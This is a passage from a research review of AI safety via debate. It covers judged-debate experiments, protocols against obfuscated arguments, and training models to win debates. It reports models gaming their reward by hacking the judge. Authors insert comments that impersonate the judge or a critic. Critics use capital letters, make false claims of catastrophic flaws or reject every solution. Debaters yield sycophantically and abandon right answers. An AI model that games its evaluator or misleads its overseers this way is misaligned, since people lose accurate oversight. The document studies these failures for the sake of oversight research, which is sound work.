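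Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and can produce more elaborate stories. The judge's own opinions could also explain it. Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters often shared Haiku's opinions, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage helps judges find the truth. If the advantage also exists for factual questions, it would help judges find the truth when debaters believe it and hinder them when both copies believe the same falsehood.

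Letting debaters choose their sides may also leave a judge's mistaken belief unchallenged, because an agreeable debater may choose to defend it. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Models rarely abandoned their view when the prompt didn't mention the judge.

A critic that is free to agree can also let errors pass. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a critic declares whether it accepts a proposed solution. When the critics erred, they usually approved a wrong solution, and they seldom invented objections to correct ones. They may have missed the flaws or been too ready to agree, but the error counts don't show which.

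### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In the best-known success for judged debate, the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judge saw the debate but not the story.

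For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by having a model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In debates, being more persuasive helped the side defending the right answer more than the side defending the wrong one. Among consultants, it helped those defending wrong answers more, possibly because the models already argued well for right answers and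 had less room to improve.

These results depended on having a way to check the quotations. Without one, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story in which it was right. People most often misjudged a debate because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the important passages out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier study, in which consultants misled people by obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent helps in this setting partly by showing the judge evidence the other side would rather leave out.

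### Judges who can see everything

If debate helps mainly by supplying missing evidence, it should help less when the judge already has that evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

When judges could not see the source text, they again did better with a debate than without help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the text. On questions about maths, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate than alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that standard training prepares models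 to answer questions directly but not to judge debates.

Debate still beat consultancy on every kind of question, but Kenton and colleagues call this a weak comparison because the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. So they looked separately at consultants who argued for the answer they would have given themselves. That answer was right on 84% of the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges believed these consultants about as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

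Overall accuracy on those questions did not improve. With 84 right answers for every 16 wrong ones, each percentage point of accuracy lost on the right answers cancels more than five points gained on the wrong ones. Catching more of the wrong answers could still matter if developers use the verdicts to train a model, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

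In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. They tested five pairings of a stronger model, as proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. The consultancy condition had no critic.

The table gives the gain from debate on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached a correct verdict.

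| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

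The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. These judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic who is better than the judge and a judge who checks what the critic says. But both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether debate needs both or only one.

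The judges who benefited scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge who copied the critic would also match its score, so the scores alone don't show that the judges recognised good objections. The transcript review is better evidence, because in it these judges worked through the solutions themselves. Either way, a judge gains little from a critic who is as likely to be wrong as the judge.

Further argument after the opening statements had almost no effect. In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the openings gave the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the strongest alternative to debate in another study was having two consultants present their cases separately. Most of the benefit may therefore come from hearing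 a second opinion rather than from watching two sides answer each other. Irving and colleagues had expected the exchange to matter because it would narrow a dispute to a point the judge could check. However, Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues tested models that had no training in debate and may have used their later turns badly.

Irrelevant features of a debate can also sway judges. AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment favoured longer arguments and were influenced by the debaters' order, so the researchers limited the length and judged each debate in both orders. In the experiment on contested questions, when debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. A judge who rewards confidence, as Yao and colleagues describe, may miss a real flaw if an opponent points it out hesitantly.

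### People changed their minds more usefully than most AI judges

In October 2026, the group that had studied debaters' beliefs reported an experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that a ban on supersonic passenger flights had constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and given up.

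About half the judges began with a true belief about the general topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist), and the other half began with a false one. Each judge chose a statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Opus defended opposite statements for three turns each. In a consultancy, one copy defended a single statement and answered the judge's questions. The study collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the procedure.

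Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, whereas accuracy after consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. In the debate group of 92 people, the number of right answers rose from 38 to 53. This group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would also have improved its score on average. The final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so on its own it isn't clearly better than guessing.

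Results from the other versions make it more likely that the effect is real. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when people read a debate they would then discuss as a group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% when they would then discuss it with two AI models. When researchers asked about a related subject after the debate, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question beforehand. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy was higher after the debate in all three cases.

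Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 62.2%. Combining people's separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Confidence was also informative, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

AI judges started with far more knowledge of the topics, and their results were mixed:

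| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost almost 8 points after consultancy, so the presence of an opponent does not explain its decline after debate. These judges were right more often than the human judges at the start, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to assess their arguments. Sonnet may have been too close to Opus in ability, and Gemma too weak.

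To make the AI judges more like the human ones, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but it moved Sonnet further towards its assigned belief. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. The judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong arguments, so these changes may reflect how each model balanced the two.

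### Panels of judges can conform too

An obvious safeguard against one judge's errors is to use several. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. Each panel contained judges with true beliefs and judges with false ones, and one side outnumbered the other by a single judge. The next table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion:

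| Panel | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave in more often than judges with a wrong one, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. If lies were easy to refute, the judges with a wrong answer should have given in more often. The false arguments may have been more persuasive, or the judges told to hold false beliefs may have followed that instruction more stubbornly. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was not significant in an analysis that took confidence into account.

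Judges who discuss a debate as a panel are holding a peer debate themselves, so they also risk conforming to one another. Requiring three copies of Sonnet to agree lowered the accuracy of their decisions from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed different models did better, but their judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models was responsible.

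### A flaw that neither side can locate

Even a perfect judge and a determined opponent may fail if the flaw in an argument is too hard to find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution for it.

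Suppose, for example, that $x$ is the product of two different, very large primes. A quick test can show that $x$ is not prime without revealing its factors, but no published method can factor a large enough $x$ in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.

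Bob, her opponent, knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. When he picks a range to dispute, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and repeats the claim. Bob has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range each time, so his chance of choosing correctly in all six rounds is one in a million. The judge then checks a few numbers, finds no factor among them and declares Alice the winner. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can win without being cleverer than Bob.

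The original proof that debate works avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factor. A later approach required the debater to write out its whole case in a form that people could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such a case can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that another AI system could follow is short. The honest side then can't fit its case within the debate.

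### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
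4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is small enough for the judge to decide.

Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points for larger errors. When she is wrong about the direction, she loses points. In the prime-number example, Bob can say that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is

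$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

So Alice gains nothing from the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that does well against it on average without using vastly more computing power than she does.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable when small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

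$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. The argument about ten ranges has a $\rho$ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each range can add up to certainty that one of them contains a factor.

The judge may therefore reject a true claim if Alice has only fragile arguments for it. Safety requires this, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a fragile argument for a truth from an obfuscated one for a falsehood. The method can also require a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims in a step. This factor is about a billion when $q$ is 10, so each step should have only a few smaller claims. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

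### Picking claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice again divides her claim into parts, but she says which parts are true, and Bob gives no probabilities. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one part at random to examine next.

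Suppose Alice's claim is true only if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17-in-66 chance, or about one in four, of finding an error. If she had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single error would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it.

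To choose fairly in more complicated arguments, Bob gives each part $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Every set of errors $B$ that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity of the argument is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such } B.$$

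With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight $t_i$ of 1/17, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50. Bob picks each part with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false part. He needs to understand how the argument fits together to do this, but he doesn't need to know which part is wrong.

If Alice keeps dividing her claims for $d$ levels, one debate has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of catching a false claim. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is one in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would give about a 99% chance of catching her, and the judge would decide one small claim each time. If each claim were divided into 99 parts at every level, checking everything would require about 970,000 decisions.

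This guarantee holds for every false claim, but prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater no matter what the other does. In the older protocol, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which would make that strategy harder to learn in training.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the judge and use the answers. For an argument with sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, any such protocol needs a number of decisions proportional to $\rho^d$. Long chains of reasoning in which every step must be right therefore remain a problem, because their sensitivity equals the number of steps and random choice does not reduce the number of decisions. An honest debater who relies on such a chain will lose unless they can find a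 less sensitive argument.

Both proofs assume that the judge decides the final small claim correctly. They show how a debate can reach a claim the judge can decide, but the guarantee no longer applies if the judge decides it wrongly, as a judge swayed by the order or length of the arguments might.

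## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most of the debates described so far used models that had no training in debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed rewarding a model for winning. A model trained this way might learn to be right, if true answers are easier to defend. It might also learn to be persuasive, because the reward depends only on the judge's verdict. If a judge prefers long answers, for example, training will push the model to write longer ones, while an untrained model will benefit from that preference only by accident.

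Early experiments trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described a first attempt, which did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), training did improve it. Both projects assigned each debater a side, which was the wrong one half the time, so they couldn't test whether training leads a model to give better answers. In more recent experiments, the model chooses its own answer.

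### How the reward can rise while accuracy falls

Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in how success is measured, without doing the task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors.

Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the model earns one point for each accepted answer, its average reward $R$ and the judge's accuracy $J$ are

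$$R = qa + (1-q)f, \qquad J = qa + (1-q)(1-f).$$

Every wrong answer that the judge accepts raises the reward and lowers the judge's accuracy. With invented numbers, training might go like this:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 65% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Average reward | 0.655 | 0.908 |
| Judge's accuracy | 86.5% | 66.8% |

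The judge's weights are the same in both columns. The judge makes more mistakes later because the model has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. A developer who saw only the reward would think the training was going well.

### An author and a critic trained together

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on another model's verdicts. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both author and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each round of training worked as follows:

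1. The author reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The author's reward, $r$, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$. If six verdicts favour the author, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
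5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights that the two roles share. The judge's weights never change.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison where they trained the model directly on them. In another comparison, they trained it without a critic. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The author started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

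To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In the notation introduced above, where $R$ is also the share of all answers that the judge accepts, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = (a-f)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{R(1-R)}}.$$

The difference $a-f$ is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, and the square root adjusts for how common right answers and acceptances are. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A useless judge can still have fairly high accuracy. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random has an accuracy of 70% but a coefficient of 0. In the invented example above, the coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.31.

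### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell, and the author's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the author's accuracy levelled off near its peak. These were the peaks on problems the model had not trained on:

| Training method | Author's peak accuracy |
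|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain at the peak is only 2 points, and the paper acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty of that gain because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. The stability after the peak matters more, because a developer has to know how often the author is right to stop training at the peak, and a developer who can measure that has little need for a judge.

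Debate may have delayed the hacking partly by slowing the training, because the debating model learned at a quarter of the usual rate and only half of each batch trained the author. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. When the researchers matched versions of the author and critic from slightly different stages of training, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the run, so the stability probably wasn't just a delay.

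The transcripts show that the judge rewarded authors trained without a critic for inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Authors trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

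Tricks that fool a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on correct answers earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised. This gap was smaller for models trained on a judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

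In one experiment, telling the model to mislead the judge made little difference in the end. The prompt told it to give wrong answers, and early in training it sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This is a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in earlier training.

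The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Hacking then set in faster, but letting the author reply to the critic partly made up for it. With this extra round, the author's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round didn't help the normal judge, much as longer debates had done little to help judges in the experiments without training.

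### Critics that learn to persuade

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, it exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer ones, and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance, but may also stop a critic from clearly explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

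Even with the limit, the critic became less honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, although one version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. If a critic always objects, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to rely on the content of the objection. Some critiques identified steps that the solution's author had skipped, while others quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

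In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a critic that may lie. The developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the author's first answer, so only the author's improvement matters. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. Their critic fell short of that ideal because it also tried to sway the judge by using capital letters and claiming to have found catastrophic flaws.

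Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed the same split between author and critic in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as judge. Training with a critic raised the author's accuracy on new problems more than training without one, but less than training on correct answers. When Qwen judged its own copies, the methods gave similar results.

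Meanwhile, the weaker judge got worse. In the four-turn version, it increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Some first agreed with the author, then called the solution incorrect in their final turn, when the author could no longer reply.

The author can still improve with such a judge if the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the right ones, but a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours right solutions. If the critic won every time, right and wrong solutions would earn the same reward, and the author would learn nothing about which to prefer. In the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, the critic with no word limit came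 close to winning every time, and the author's accuracy collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used and judge most of the solutions. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team artificially weakened Qwen by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

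Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debates, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. However, the main Google DeepMind experiment had both features and its judge stayed accurate for much longer, so they can't be the whole explanation. The word limit is another possible cause, since Qwen's critiques could run to several hundred words. Wells and colleagues' results are also preliminary. They ran each method once and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

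### Whether the critic needs training

If the critic's main job is to keep the author honest, an untrained critic might be enough. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, without changing any weights. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge. If the judge's scores rank a solution $k$th from the bottom among $N$, the chance that it is the best of $n$ random draws is

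$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and about an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. Raising $n$ therefore has a similar effect to training that pushes a model towards whatever the judge likes.

On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions more strongly for the judge's approval eventually made them less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an update of the 2018 experiment with images, reports a similar result. Stronger selection made consultancy less accurate but left debate's accuracy unchanged. Debate barely beat an average of the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent seemed to limit hacking rather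 than help the judge find the truth.

Yet when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not train alongside the author, the results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn too. The two findings may be compatible, because selection only picks from what an untrained model already writes, while training can teach an author new tricks that an untrained critic misses. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 problems in their main tests and say they can't rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

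### Mistakes that a judge makes every time

A judge can err at random or make the same mistake every time. Asking it eight times and averaging the verdicts, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, reduces random errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an earlier theoretical post, treats consistent errors as a separate problem, since asking again repeats them.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies this concern to debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller claims. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 1% of small claims, and a debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 of them. On average, the judge will be wrong about ten of those claims, and the debater needs only one. A judge that is right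 about 99% of randomly chosen claims may therefore still be fooled by a debater that has learned which claims it gets wrong.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries might help. If three judges were each wrong about 1% of claims, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong about only 0.03%. But if all three made the same mistakes, the jury would still be wrong about 1%.

AI judges share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was about as useful as two independent ones because the judges' errors were correlated. *SLMJury* (2026) tested whether small models could tell right answers from wrong ones. Its ten juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55%.

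When Carro and colleagues enlarged a panel of identical AI judges from three to seven, the accuracy of its vote rose only from 53.8% to 56.3%, which could be chance. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the debaters in that experiment weren't trained against the panel, so the result doesn't show whether a mixed panel would stay accurate against a debater that had learned its weaknesses.

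People have consistent weaknesses too. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among them in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined how people judged debates with arguments that targeted such biases. Judges who based their verdicts on physical or other concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small. A debate about taste or policy may offer no such evidence.

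### Questions without an answer key

These training experiments were possible because they used math problems with known answers, which let researchers count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. Without an answer key, researchers would see only the reward, which can rise because the answers improve or because the models get better at persuading the judge.

The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could also solve many of the problems itself, which gave it a way to resist a persuasive critic. A judge has no such check when deciding whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is promising. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such questions.

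In one respect, though, mathematics may have made the judge's task harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Finding a mistake was therefore not always enough, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself. If the judge were assessing the reasoning instead, one bad step could be enough to reject a solution.

A critic that can recognize correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to the critic's arguments.

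For questions with no checkable answer, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a stronger AI judge's judgments could be used in place of known correct answers. This judge would be kept out of the training and could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But if both judges favour confident prose, the stronger one would approve the same bad answers, and the experiment would miss the hacking.

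## Ways to make agents yield to good arguments and resist bad ones

A remedy for sycophancy in debate should raise beneficial switches relative to harmful ones. Making agents switch less often is easier but doesn't achieve this. Suppose an agent starts at 70% accuracy, then corrects 40% of its errors in debate and gives up 10% of its right answers. Debate raises its accuracy by 5 points. If a prompt makes the agent half as likely to switch in either direction, the gain falls to 2.5 points. If the agent instead gave up 25% of its right answers, debate would lower its accuracy by 5.5 points, and the same prompt would halve the loss. The prompt would look like a success, but the agent would still be less accurate than it was before the debate.

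A fair test therefore has to include agents that start out wrong and could learn from a peer, but several tests of proposed remedies leave them out.

### Telling agents to think for themselves

Hao and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4o's prompt that told the agent to re-evaluate the question independently before revising its answer. The agent was to change its answer only if it could name a concrete reason why the first one was wrong or incomplete and another was better. They tested this when agents saw their peers' answers but not the reasoning behind them.

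The first test used the 1,466 cases in which an agent had the right answer and kept it when alone. In the 20% of these cases where a statistical model predicted that harmful switches were most likely, the instruction cut the rate of such switches from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It had no significant benefit in a random 20%. Every agent in this test began with the right answer, so stubbornness could only help. Nobody can pick out such cases without already knowing the answers.

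In the second test, Hao and colleagues used only information available after the first round to rank all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer, and applied the instruction to the top fifth. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0. Switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy, fell the most, by 5.5 points.

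Agents may also have found it hard to follow the instruction to re-examine their initial reasoning, because the prompt contained only their earlier answer. The instruction might work better if agents could read the reasons on both sides.

Political scientists have found that people show less partisan bias on factual questions when they are paid for right answers, so Wynn and colleagues tried a similar incentive with agents. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total. The agents did not give up right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

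This kind of incentive helps people who know the right answer but would rather say something else. It does little for an agent that yields because it takes its peers' agreement as evidence, and it could even make that agent defer more. The analysis covered only harmful switches, so it doesn't show whether beneficial ones rose too.

### Mixing stubborn and agreeable agents

Yao and colleagues define sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's task. A debater's task is to maintain an accurate position when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the responses objectively. Besides the disagreement collapse rate, they measured how often each agent abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. They also had GPT-5-mini score each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it echoed the others instead of reasoning independently.

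On common-sense questions, debaters with higher echo scores also abandoned more right answers, with a correlation of 0.90. Yao and colleagues infer that superficial agreement leads agents to abandon right answers. But GPT-5-mini, which assigned the echo scores, was instructed to look for agents switching to match the others' answers, so the two measures partly count the same events.

Yao and colleagues then wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that agrees even at the expense of accuracy, and tested every combination in pairs of agents. The worst pairs were usually the most agreeable. They recommend pairing a troublemaker with a peacemaker, because a mixed pair maintains some disagreement but can still reach a conclusion.

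The evidence for mixing personalities is weak. For two copies of Qwen3-32B on the common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations. The pair with no assigned personality scored 83.6%, which the best of 45 could easily beat by luck. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3-70B, the range was 79.0% to 82.1%, and both models in the best pair were troublemakers. A single Qwen scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs. Changing the judge's personality made little difference.

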